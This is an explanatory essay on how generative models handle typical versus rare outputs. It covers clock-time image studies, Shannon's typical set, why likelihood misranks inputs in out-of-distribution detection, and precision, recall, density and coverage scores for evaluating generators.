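# Do generative models reproduce typical outputs more reliably than atypical ones?

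## What typical, average and most probable mean

A generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, is a program that learns from a large collection of examples (texts, photographs, sound recordings, molecules) and then produces new ones of the same kind. When asked for a face or a wristwatch, it will usually return a convincing, ordinary one. It may not do as well with a face of unusual proportions or a watch showing twenty-five to three, so anyone who means to rely on it for unusual cases has to check those separately.

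Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image models for three identical clocks in a row without specifying a time. In 67% of the images, all three clocks showed 10:10, the time watch advertisements have favoured for decades. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 current models in the set for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, with the times written in digits. All three clocks were right in 34% of those images, or 19% under stricter tolerances, and a quarter of the dials still showed 10:10. The study is the work of one independent researcher, who used AI models to read the dials. The two main readers agreed on 96% of the dials, but no human has yet audited the cases where they agreed. Still, reading errors would have to be very large to explain these results.

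Older generators did worse. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, all from before 2025. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6° of the requested time. Six degrees is one minute on the minute hand, whereas Cazzaniga allowed five minutes, so the two figures can't be used to measure how quickly generators improved.

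"Typical" and "reliably" each have several meanings, and a model can look good or bad depending on which ones a tester uses. The clocks suggest that generators do typical things well and atypical things badly, but a test using other meanings could give a different result.

### Distributions, and the models that learn them

A probability distribution assigns each possible output a probability, and these probabilities sum to one. When outputs vary continuously, as pixel brightness does, it instead assigns each output a density, which is probability per unit of volume, and only regions of outputs have a probability. The training data come from one distribution, and the model's outputs form another. The reference distribution is whichever one the tester uses to judge which outputs are typical.

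The choice of reference can reverse the conclusion. A working wall clock shows a time between 10:06 and 10:14 about 1% of the time. The image models greatly exaggerate 10:10 by that standard, but they may be reproducing its frequency in product photographs accurately. Cazzaniga's design does not test where the tendency comes from, and nobody has published a count of the clocks in these models' training sets.

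Several families of models learn distributions, and *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) compares them by where randomness enters.

Autoregressive models, which include nearly all large language models, build a sequence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones so far, and the program draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the exact probability the model assigns to the whole text.

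Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until an image remains. To train one, developers add known noise to real images and have the network predict it. The trained model produces good samples, but the density it assigns to a particular image is usually intractable to compute.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image in one pass, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. A GAN does not define an explicit probability density. The generator can also end up producing a few convincing kinds of image and omitting the rest of the data, a failure called mode collapse.

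Instead of generating images, a classifier takes a finished input and returns probabilities for labels such as "clock" or "compass". The discriminator in a GAN is a classifier, and classifiers' internal representations are one way to identify which examples of a category are central and which are outliers.

Tewari stresses the difference between drawing samples and computing probabilities, and theorists have built artificial distributions where one is easy and the other is hard under standard cryptographic or complexity assumptions. In practice, a tester with access to a language model's probabilities can look up how improbable a given output was. With a GAN, the tester has to generate many outputs and count, which is often the only workable method with a diffusion model too.

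### A hundred tosses of a coin

"The normal output" can mean the mean, the mode or the typical set. The mean is the average of the outputs. The mode is the single most probable output, though the word can also refer to a local peak of the distribution. The typical set contains the outputs whose log-probability is close to the distribution's average log-probability, and together these have almost all the probability. The three can differ even for repeated flips of a biased coin.

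Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and one output is a run of 100 tosses. The most probable run is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. Its probability is 0.6 to the power of 100, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so it will almost certainly never occur. Any particular run with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such runs, and together they account for 8% of the probability. Runs with 50 to 70 heads account for about 97%. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the average run has 0.6 in every position, which no coin can produce.

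Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave the general result behind this. Let p(x) be the probability of a sequence x of n symbols, and let H be the entropy, the average of −log p per symbol. Then x belongs to the typical set if

|−(1/n) log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. For this coin H is 0.971 bits per toss. A tolerance of 0.06 bits admits exactly the runs with 50 to 70 heads. The run of a hundred heads scores 0.737 bits per toss, which misses H by 0.234. Shannon proved that for any tolerance, however small, the sequences outside the set have a total probability that shrinks towards zero as n grows. The all-heads run stays 0.234 away at every length, so longer runs never bring it in. For most purposes, he noted, one can treat long sequences as though there were only 2 to the power of Hn of them, all equally probable.

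The gap in probability between the most probable sequence and a typical one grows with the length of the run. In *Bayesian inference*, Loredo and Wolpert (2024) consider 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. A run of 1,000 heads is roughly 10¹²⁰ times more probable than any particular run with 800 heads, but in practice it never happens.

Language models have a direct counterpart. Under greedy decoding the program takes the most probable token at each step and draws nothing at random. Apply that to a perfect model of the 60% coin and it prints heads a hundred times. The training did not fail; the distribution inside the model is exactly right, and the output resembles nothing in the data. (With real text, greedy decoding need not even find the most probable sequence, since a likely first word can lead into unlikely continuations.)

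### A cloud with nothing in the middle

The same thing happens with continuous outputs, where intuition is probably less reliable. A sample from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is a list of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean and the mode are both at the origin, a list of 1,000 zeros. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each. The distance itself is therefore close to the square root of 1,000, which is 31.6, and about 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the origin.

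The density at the origin is nonetheless about 10²¹⁷ times higher than where the samples fall. Loredo and Wolpert explain that volume grows fast enough with distance to outweigh the fall in density, so the probability concentrates in a thin shell. Even in 30 dimensions, the shell is about 5.4 standard deviations from the origin.

For this Gaussian, with natural logarithms, the quantity inside the absolute value bars of the typical-set formula equals ½(|x|²/n − 1), where |x| is the distance from the origin. It is zero at a distance of √n. At the origin it is −½, so the origin is outside the typical set for any tolerance below ½.

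Diffusion models start from this kind of noise. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for starting noise that makes a video model show rare but plausible failures, such as a robot arm spilling coffee beans or a car colliding. In its driving model, the noise has about a million dimensions. A vector of zeros has high density, but random sampling almost never produces anything like it. Noise from outside the typical set can give implausible or degraded video, so the search penalizes noise vectors whose length differs from the square root of the number of dimensions.

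They also needed penalties for correlations between entries and for patterns in the frequency spectrum, because the definition depends only on log-probability, and very odd objects can have an ordinary log-probability. A list of a thousand ones lies at a distance of 31.6 from the origin, so it satisfies the formula, but it looks nothing like random noise. Sixty heads in a row followed by forty tails also belongs to the coin's typical set. Some image models even give high density to pictures that look unnatural. An output that is typical in the everyday sense has to resemble real outputs in other ways too.

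### Why an average of examples need not be an example

The mean of a Gaussian is its densest point, but the mean of a distribution with two clusters can fall where there are almost no outputs. Suppose half of all outputs gather around −3 and half around +3, each group normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is 0, where the density is about 30 million times lower than at either peak, so in practice the distribution produces no outputs near its mean.

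The average of a set of images almost never looks like a typical image from the set. If a photograph of a clock at 2:35 is averaged pixel by pixel with one of the same clock at 6:50, the result has four faint hands. Averaging photographs from all times of day blurs the hands into a grey disc. The effect is milder in portraits, which blur where the faces differ.

This matters for how models learn, because a network that minimises squared error scores best when it returns the average of all the images consistent with its input. Diffusion training also uses a squared error, but applies it to the noise at each level of corruption. When the input is almost pure noise, the best single guess at the finished picture is a blur. Only the small steps that follow settle the sample on one specific image, such as a clock with one pair of hands. A model trained with the same error to produce the image in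 a single step would return the blur. Average scores can also mislead, since an expected loss may not match the loss on any ordinary case.

### The psychologist's sense of typical

Psychologists use "typical" differently, to describe a good example of a category. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate members of a category by how good an example each was, and their ratings agreed closely. They rated a robin as a very good example of a bird and a penguin as a poor one, even though people know that a penguin is a bird. People also confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis traced the ratings largely to shared features. The best examples share the most features with other members of their category and the fewest with members of neighbouring categories. Psychologists call these central examples prototypes.

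Centrality and frequency often go together, which makes the two senses easy to confuse, but one can occur without the other. Chickens are the most numerous birds on earth, yet they rank near the bottom of Rosch's ratings of how good an example of a bird each kind is. A good example can also be rare in a particular source. Advertisements rarely show a watch at 6:50, although that time is not rare elsewhere and the watch is as good an example of a watch as one at 10:10.

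Researchers also apply the idea of a prototype to neural networks. A classifier converts each input into a long list of numbers before it assigns a label, and researchers treat the inputs whose lists are closest to the average for their class as its prototypes. This average is a point in a space of many dimensions and, like the other averages, quite possibly has no real input near it. Whether people would also choose the inputs closest to it as good examples has to be tested for each network.

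None of these senses covers errors. A clock dial with two sixes is rare, but it is malformed rather than atypical. If a prompt asks for a clock showing 2:35 and the model draws a well-formed clock showing 10:10, the image is typical but shows the wrong time.

### What "more reliably" could mean

On one reading, the question is whether a model that samples freely produces each kind of output as often as it occurs in the reference distribution. Suppose a program imitates the 60% coin by printing only runs with exactly 60 heads. Each run would look plausible on its own, but a real coin gives exactly 60 heads only 8% of the time, and about 3% of its runs have fewer than 50 heads or more than 70. The fault can be detected only by examining many outputs together.

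Checking that outputs are valid does not show how much of the possible range a model covers. Tewari describes a formal game, introduced by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in which a learner sees examples from a hidden set and succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces is new and belongs to the set. The learner can succeed while covering only a small part of the set, and theorists have since studied the trade-off between validity and breadth.

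On a second reading, the question is whether a model produces an atypical output when someone asks for it. A model can do this even if its rates are very poor, and it can also fail when its rates are good, as four of Cazzaniga's models show. The first column of figures counts single dials, and the others count images in which all three clocks were right.

| Model | No time requested: dials at 10:10 | Time in digits | Hands described in words | Words plus a drawn dial |
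|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Seedream 5 Pro nearly always falls back on 10:10, yet it drew every requested time when the request came in digits. A tester who looked only at its free samples would write it off. Ideogram 4.5 gives varied clocks when left alone and got no image fully right from digits. These are small samples, but a second platform gave the same pattern for both: 46 of 54 dials at 10:10 and 18 of 18 images right for Seedream, 2 of 54 and 0 of 18 for Ideogram. (Variety is also weaker than the right rate. Ideogram's spread of times might match no real collection of clocks.)

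The last column shows that a failed request doesn't always mean the model can't draw the image. Ideogram got none of the nine clocks right from the digits but seven with a drawn dial attached, so it can render those hand positions. Some models also copied the flat look of the drawing, which may have made the clocks easier to draw or read, and Cazzaniga does not claim to have isolated the mechanism.

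The third reading is stability, meaning that the model still produces what was requested when the wording, subject or source of the inputs changes. Seedream's fall from nine to six when words replaced digits is a small hint of instability, though on the second platform it fell only from 18 to 16. Güzelant and colleagues ran a larger test, asking for a given fraction of a round object such as a pizza. Pretrained models managed about 20%, often returning the whole object or a conventional slice. The researchers then added trainable components to Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of the oldest models in their comparison, and gave it the angles directly. Accuracy rose to 89.5%. It was 88.8% for kinds of object absent from the added training and 84.9% for fractions absent from it. An old model could therefore learn to draw the unusual amounts, and most of what it learned carried over to cases outside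 its added training.

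## Choosing a measure of typicality

A clock shows one time, so Cazzaniga could judge typicality by reading each dial and counting how many showed 10:10. A portrait, a paragraph or a recording of brain activity has no such single reading, so the tester has to choose a numerical measure of typicality. There are five main candidates.

| Measure | What the tester computes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
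| Log-likelihood | The logarithm of the probability or density a model assigns to the output | A model whose probabilities the tester can compute |
| Typicality test | How far the log-likelihood lies from its average over ordinary data | The same model, plus ordinary examples to set the average and a threshold |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | The distance to the closest reference example, in the feature space of a trained network | Reference examples and a suitable network |
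| Frequency | The share of training examples that are of the same kind | The training data and a way to label it |
| Human ratings | The average score from people who judge how good an example the output is | Raters, time and a well-chosen question |

Much of the evidence about these measures comes from out-of-distribution detection, the related problem of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. For a model of animals, a house number is an invalid output rather than an atypical one. Detecting it should be easier than ranking valid outputs from common to rare, so a measure that fails at detection deserves little trust for ranking, though one that succeeds may still rank poorly.

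### What log-likelihood measures

Log-likelihood takes little compute to calculate for a language model. One pass of the network over a text gives the log-probability of every token, and the tester adds these up, provided the company that runs the model makes them available. A diffusion model takes more work because the tester has to follow the image back to noise in many small steps and track how the density changes. Tracking the density requires derivatives that take about twice as much compute as the network's ordinary output.

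*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) showed that likelihood alone cannot pick out a model's training set, so a low score is not a reliable sign that an input is atypical. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) than to CIFAR-10 images. Models trained on pictures of clothing did the same with handwritten digits. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) points out that sorting images by likelihood works worse than guessing on these pairs of datasets. Yet the CIFAR-10 models never seemed to generate house numbers.

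Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, extracted densities from a GAN trained on handwritten digits. Simple images received high densities, and the most likely digits were all 1s. Ones are no more common than other digits in that dataset, but they are mostly black background and very alike. They therefore lie close together when compared pixel by pixel, which gives them high density. When the researchers removed every 1 from the training set and trained a new GAN, 1s still had the highest densities.

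The unusual part of an image can have very little effect on its score. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, list a diffusion model that averages 2.99 bits per value on such images, or about 9,200 bits per image. Suppose clock photographs of that size had a similar total, and showed 10:10 sixty-four times as often as 6:50. That difference in frequency would change the score by six bits, which is less than the effect of a slightly rougher wall behind the clock.

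Density also depends on how the data are represented. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to all such scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. If a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every value has the same density. If the number is then squared, values near 0 have the highest density, although only the scale has changed. The probabilities of whole regions and of discrete texts don't have this problem.

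Using a model that fits the data better does not reliably correct the ranking. Li and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, and those that fitted new faces best were not consistently better at distinguishing faces from CIFAR-10 photographs.

### What the densest images look like

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest probability density. An ordinary random sampler adds a little randomness at each step as it removes noise. Their sampler does the same down to a chosen noise level and then stops adding randomness, which pushes the image towards its most probable completion. The method finds this completion almost exactly when the data are Gaussian, but only approximately for photographs. On CIFAR-10, they compared the results with 512 ordinary samples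 at each noise level, and none of the ordinary samples had a higher density.

The high-density images did not look like good photographs. When the sampler switched early, with a lot of noise left, it tended to return blank pictures. Switching at moderate noise gave cartoon drawings, even though the training sets contained no cartoons, and switching late gave blurry photographs.

In a second experiment, Karczewski and colleagues scored the likelihood of 192 real photographs of faces at seven levels of blur, starting from none. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Across the 1,344 images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the picture held, measured by compressed file size. The blurred pictures widen the range of values, so the correlation among ordinary photographs may well be lower. Still, a tester who used likelihood to measure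 typicality would rank a blurred face as more typical than the sharp original.

These image models date from before 2025, but a newer kind of model behaves the same way on other data. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a flow-matching model, a close relative of diffusion models, on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. They then altered test recordings and measured how well various scores separated the altered copies from the originals. They report the chance that a score ranks a random altered recording as more abnormal than a random original, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they removed all activity above 15 Hz, which smooths the signal, likelihood got 0.016, meaning that it almost always ranked the altered recording as more normal than the original.

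### The most probable text

The most probable text can also be atypical. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne built an exact search for the most probable output of an English-to-German translation model. For more than half of the test sentences, that output was an empty translation. Each added word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so an empty translation can be more probable than any full sentence even when its own probability is tiny.

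Ari Holtzman and colleagues found a different failure in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released the same year. When they searched for high-probability continuations of a passage, the model repeated the same phrases in a loop, and each repetition made the next more probable. The model assigned lower probabilities to human writing, and those probabilities varied more from word to word.

Those models are small and old, but even a perfect model could have an empty mode. Suppose one translation in 100,000 in the training data is blank by mistake, and each word of a good 20-word translation has a probability of one half. The full translation then has a probability of about one in a million, about a tenth of the blank's. Davis Yoshida and colleagues made this argument about contaminated data in 2023, and found that LLaMA-7B, a larger model than the earlier ones, still had degenerate modes.

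A tester who only wants to compare texts can divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, which removes most of the advantage of short outputs. Repetitive loops still score high, because their later words are all highly probable.

### The typicality test

If very high scores are as suspicious as very low ones, an obvious remedy is to measure the distance from an ordinary score. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a statistical test. They argued that ordinary inputs belong to the model's typical set, which need not include its densest region. The test goes as follows:

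1. Compute the log-likelihood of many ordinary examples, take the average and flip its sign. This estimates the entropy, H.
2. Do the same for the batch of inputs under test, and take the absolute difference from H.
3. Draw many batches of the same size from the ordinary examples, record the difference for each, and set a threshold that (say) 95% of them stay below.
4. Flag the tested batch if its difference is above the threshold.

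The test works with any model whose likelihood the tester can compute or closely approximate, and it requires almost no further computation once the likelihoods are known. Nalisnick and colleagues reported that it detected out-of-distribution data in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

Larger batches make the test more sensitive, since the average of 50 scores fluctuates about seven times less than a single score. But the result for a batch doesn't identify which of its members are unusual, and a batch that mixes blurry images with very busy ones can have an ordinary average. Testing whether each output is typical requires a batch size of one, at which the test is least sensitive.

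Bomatter and Gouk used that single-item version on the brain recordings. It scored 0.975 on the smoothed signals, compared with 0.016 for plain likelihood. It helped much less elsewhere. It scored 0.521 when two electrode channels were swapped and between 0.504 and 0.546 when slow activity was removed, all close to guessing. When every channel was shuffled, the typicality test scored 0.726 and plain likelihood 0.823. The shuffled recordings mostly had low likelihoods, so penalising high likelihoods as well seems to have made them harder to detect.

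Another method outperformed both in every condition on the main dataset. It runs the model backwards to turn a recording into noise, then checks whether that noise looks like the Gaussian noise the model starts from. Seo and colleagues had to enforce much the same property in their search. The method scored 0.754 on the two swapped channels. Bomatter and Gouk helped develop it, so an outside comparison would be welcome. They also found that a diagnostic classifier did worse on the 1% of unaltered recordings with the most extreme noise scores. They suspect these recordings were rare but genuine, which would make them atypical in the sense that matters here.

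### Training images outside the typical set

Friedman and Weiss ran the typicality test on GANs, and the training images failed it.

A GAN doesn't provide a density, so they first had to estimate one. They assumed that an image is the generator's output plus a small amount of Gaussian noise, and estimated the density with a procedure that moves step by step from random inputs towards inputs that reproduce the image. Each image required four runs of about 5,000 gradient computations each. They then scored images from the GAN itself to estimate H, and set the threshold so that 95% of batches of 50 generated images would pass.

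For every GAN tested this way, the average score of the training images fell outside the permitted range. In some cases the average score of the house-number images was closer to it. The GANs included StyleGAN-XL, which makes convincing pictures and had excellent results on the standard measures of image quality and variety. A version trained only on photographs of herons gave higher densities to house numbers and plain blocks of colour than to heron photographs outside its training set. The heron photographs to which it gave the highest densities had low contrast and large flat areas.

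The assumed noise affects this result. Friedman and Weiss could usually find an input that reproduced a generated image almost exactly, but for a training photograph the best match was typically a realistic picture of a different bird, with an error about ten times larger. Under Gaussian noise, a larger pixel error means a lower density, even if the two birds are equally ordinary. The difference in density might be smaller under a noise model that tolerated changes of pose. Friedman and Weiss accept that Gaussian noise may be too simple, though they think it is fair for comparing one GAN with another.

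Either way, the GAN's density is a poor measure of what is typical of its training data. Most of the training photographs would count as atypical under it, so a test of how well the GAN produces atypical images would in fact test how well it produces ordinary herons.

### Objections to the typical set

Zhang and colleagues think the typicality test rests on a wrong explanation. That explanation, which others developed from an idea of Nalisnick and colleagues, is that house numbers have high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs but don't turn up in samples because they occupy so little volume. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible. One wouldn't expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution however many images one drew, so its true density there should be zero. They conclude that the models estimate the density wrongly, and that an error large enough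 to mislead the detector can be far too small to notice in the models' samples.

They show this with a toy case in which the true distribution consists of a million equally likely images and never produces any of 10,000 foreign images. If a model mistakenly gives the foreign images slightly more than 1% of the probability, each of them becomes more probable than each real image, while about 99% of samples remain correct. With only 100 foreign images, an error of about one part in 10,000 is enough, and the model's average log-likelihood on real data barely changes.

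They admit that the zero-density assumption is untestable, but some evidence supports them. They retrained an image model with an added penalty on the density of foreign images, and this did not lower its likelihood on ordinary images. So models exist that fit the data equally well without the anomaly, but normal training doesn't produce them. Krusinga and colleagues disagree about the cause. They believe the density estimates are often accurate and that density over pixels is hard to interpret. Their first digit experiment fits that view, because real 1s are close together. The second fits it less well, since a distribution with no 1s should not assign them the highest density.

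The other objection, from Zhang and colleagues, is that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary for detecting foreign inputs. For 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set leaves out the all-heads run. Replacing one particular run with 75 heads by the all-heads run keeps the set the same size and slightly increases its probability, because all heads is about 850 billion times more probable than the run it replaces. If the only reason to trust the typical set is that it is small and holds nearly all the probability, the altered set is at least as good.

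Despite the swap, I suspect most people would still call the all-heads run the odd one out. They would be counting heads, but the probabilities give no reason to treat the number of heads as more important than, for instance, the length of the longest streak.

Li and colleagues make the same point with a high-dimensional Gaussian. In 1,000 dimensions, a list of zeros is extremely atypical by length, but it is typical by the average of its entries, which is close to zero in an ordinary sample. A list of ones has a typical length, but its average of 1 is about 32 standard deviations too high. Using log-likelihood as the feature means judging typicality by length in this case, but log-likelihood depends on how the data are represented.

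Zhang and colleagues also prove that no test that reduces an input to one number can detect every foreign source. Such a test gives many different inputs the same number, so some foreign source can always reproduce the ordinary spread of scores. A tester therefore has to specify in advance which differences the test should detect.

### Distances between features

One way to measure typicality is to choose a network whose internal features respond to the relevant properties, pass the reference examples and the outputs through it, and measure how far each output lies from its nearest reference example. This takes one pass per item plus a search, which is a modest amount of computation even for large sets. The density and coverage metrics, which evaluate whole collections of outputs, use the same kind of distance.

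In the GAN study, Friedman and Weiss used a distance designed to follow human judgements of visual similarity. The simple nearest-neighbour detector beat guessing on every dataset, but most of the GANs did worse than guessing when the researchers judged images by their distance from the GAN's range of images. The foreign images were house numbers and blocks of colour, so this was not a demanding test.

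Features are misleading when training did not require the network to learn the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and a distance-based detector scored 0.537, barely better than guessing. Irrelevant features also make detection worse. For networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised detection scores by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the foreign data, and the best directions for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others. Detection improved slowly with network size, and even the largest network in the comparison, trained on 142 million images, could not fully separate the hardest foreign dataset.

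Nearest-neighbour distance can also make a rare output look typical. If a model copies the strangest image in the reference set, the copy's distance is zero. Measuring the distance to the tenth-nearest example instead avoids this, unless the reference set itself contains many copies of that image.

### Counting examples and asking people

Frequency in the training data is the most direct measure of typicality in the statistical sense. The tester sorts the training examples into kinds and counts the examples of each kind. Few outsiders can do this for a commercial model, because most don't have its training data.

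Measuring typicality by frequency requires deciding how finely to sort the data. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the animals are dogs and breeds are equally common within each species, each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the data and each cat breed 5%. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, even though dogs and cats are equally common overall.

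Labelling errors matter more for rare kinds than for common ones. Suppose a kind makes up one image in 10,000, and the tester labels a random sample of 100,000. About ten images should be of that kind. A labelling program that wrongly assigns one in a thousand of the other images to it would add about a hundred more, making the count about eleven times the true number. People need to check the rare labels by hand, which is feasible because there are few of them.

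Human ratings capture the psychologist's sense of "typical". Researchers usually show people an item and its category name, ask them to score it on a scale, and average the scores. This is slow and expensive for thousands of outputs, and material such as brain recordings needs expert raters. The ratings are also a poor estimate of frequency, since chickens are common birds but get low ratings. The wording of the question matters too, because "how good an example is this?" and "how often do you see one like this?" can produce different rankings.

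Model scores agree with such ratings to varying degrees. In 2015, Brenden Lake and colleagues found that image classifiers could predict people's typicality ratings for photographs of objects without being trained to do so. In 2021, Kanishka Misra and colleagues compared the probabilities that language models assigned to statements about category members with human judgements, and found only a modest match. Two years later, Gaël Le Mens and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly how typical a book description was of its genre. Its answers followed human judgements more closely than earlier automatic measures did. These are all older systems, and the results don't show how well a current model would rate unusual outputs, but they do suggest that asking a model for a rating and reading its probabilities are different measurements.

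### A workable choice

The tester should choose the reference distribution first, then the features, then the measure. For clocks, the reference might be product photographs or working clocks on walls, and the feature might be the time shown. The measure is then the frequency of each time in the reference collection, so the tester doesn't need to estimate a density over pixels. For outputs that are harder to describe, such as portraits or short stories, distances in a feature space are a reasonable substitute if the network that computes the features can separate the cases the tester cares about. The tester can check this with a small set of examples known to be common or rare.

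The measure should be independent of the model under test. A model that has lost part of the data may also assign that part a low probability, so its own score would class the missing outputs as rare and make their absence seem acceptable. The GANs' scores were even worse, placing ordinary training images outside the typical set. The model's likelihood is still useful as a second measure, because a gap between an output's frequency in the reference data and the probability the model assigns it may indicate a fault.

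Finally, people should rate a few hundred outputs sampled from across the range of scores. If the goal is to identify central examples, the measure should agree with the raters about as well as they agree with each other. If the goal is to identify common ones, the raters should mainly confirm that the outputs at the rare end are valid and have the feature that the measure detected. The sample should include some blurred copies, blank outputs and repetitive texts. If the measure ranks those as the most typical, it is measuring simplicity, and the tester needs a different measure.

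## Checking whether rare outputs appear at their true rate

The simplest test is to draw many outputs without asking for anything in particular and count how many are of the rare kind. The tester needs a reference distribution and a way to recognise that kind. Suppose 5% of the clocks in a reference collection have square dials. A generator with the right rate would produce about 50 square dials in 1,000 draws, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count of 10 would be strong evidence that the generator produces too few.

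The rarer a kind of output is, the more draws it takes to measure its rate. To measure a rate to within about 20% of its value, the tester needs roughly 100 occurrences. That takes 2,000 draws for a kind that makes up 5% of the distribution, but 100,000 for one that makes up 0.1%. If a kind never appears in n draws, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/n.

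Counting works only for groups the tester thinks to look for, so researchers have developed scores for comparing two whole collections without naming any groups.

### Four scores built from neighbouring examples

The scores compare N reference examples with M generated outputs, after a network has converted them all into lists of features. Around each reference example, the tester draws a ball just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference examples (k is often 5). These are the reference balls. The generated balls surround the generated outputs in the same way. The four scores are then:

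- precision = (number of generated outputs inside at least one reference ball) / M
- recall = (number of reference examples inside at least one generated ball) / N
- density = (sum, over all generated outputs, of the number of reference balls containing each one) / (kM)
- coverage = (number of reference balls containing at least one generated output) / N

Precision and density measure fidelity, meaning how closely the outputs resemble reference examples. Recall and coverage measure how much of the reference variety the model reproduces. Unlike coverage, recall can be inflated by a single bad output far from everything else, because its large ball can include many reference examples the model never imitated.

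A model can score well on fidelity while missing a group. Suppose the reference set has 950 round clocks and 50 square ones, and the two groups are far apart in feature space. The model generates 1,000 clocks, and within each group its outputs follow the reference distribution exactly. With k = 5, the expected scores are as follows (clipped coverage is a newer score, explained below).

| Square dials generated | Density | Coverage | Clipped coverage |
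|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (the right rate) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Density is 1.00 in every row, and precision barely changes, because each clock the model does produce is as close to its reference neighbours as a real one would be.

Even a perfect model gets about 0.97 for coverage. With equal numbers of real and generated clocks, each successive neighbour of a reference clock is equally likely to be real or generated. The ball around the reference clock is empty if the first five neighbours are all real, which happens about once in 32 times. A tester who doesn't know this could easily mistake 0.92 for a slight general imperfection when the model has lost an entire group. The model that makes only a fifth of the square dials it should make scores just 0.015 or so below a perfect model, because one output is enough to fill a ball and can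 fill several at once. Counting the square dials shows the shortfall much more clearly, since there are 10 instead of 50.

### How outliers in the real data inflate density

An unusual reference example is far from its neighbours, so its ball is very large. Thousands of poor outputs can fall inside it, and each one raises the density score.

In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) found an extreme case in RESFLOW, a generator from 2019. Its density on CIFAR-10 was 2.47, where 1 should mean a perfect match. Of the 50,000 reference balls, 48,373 contained no generated images, while four contained more than 10,000 each. Those four were centred on photographs of a mostly grey ship, a cat against a background of the same colour, a horse that seems to have two legs, and a toy ship on a stand. Plain coverage would have revealed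 the problem, since only 3% of the balls contained any generated images.

Salvy and colleagues propose two corrected scores. Clipped density limits every ball's radius to the median, caps each output's contribution at 1, and divides the result by the score that real images get when compared with one another. RESFLOW's score then falls to 0.00. Clipped coverage leaves the radii unchanged but counts the generated outputs in each reference ball, giving the ball full credit only if it contains at least k. It then rescales the average so that a collection in which 20% of the images are noise scores 0.8.

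The shorter radii may leave a valid but atypical output, one in a sparse region, outside every ball. A model can therefore raise its clipped density by avoiding sparse regions. Salvy and colleagues give this explanation for the high score of DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, when it used guidance. Before the final division, the model scored 0.29 without guidance and 0.63 with it, while real images scored about 0.39. The final score is capped at 1 because the goal is to match the real data, so the guided model received the maximum. A tester therefore has to read clipped density alongside a measure of coverage.

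Clipped coverage responded to a missing group in a controlled test. Salvy and colleagues added photographs of trucks to a reference set of other CIFAR-10 photographs, but not to the comparison set. The score fell as they added more trucks, even though trucks never made up more than about 0.125% of the reference set. But a group that small should lower the score by only about 0.001. In a separate test with 50,000 ImageNet images, repeating the measurement on different images gave a standard deviation of up to 0.008, so a tester would probably not notice the missing trucks outside a controlled test.

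The choice of features also affects the scores. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, scored models of human drivers and of people handing over objects, using density and coverage among other measures. The scores and the ranking of the models changed substantially depending on how the researchers represented the movements.

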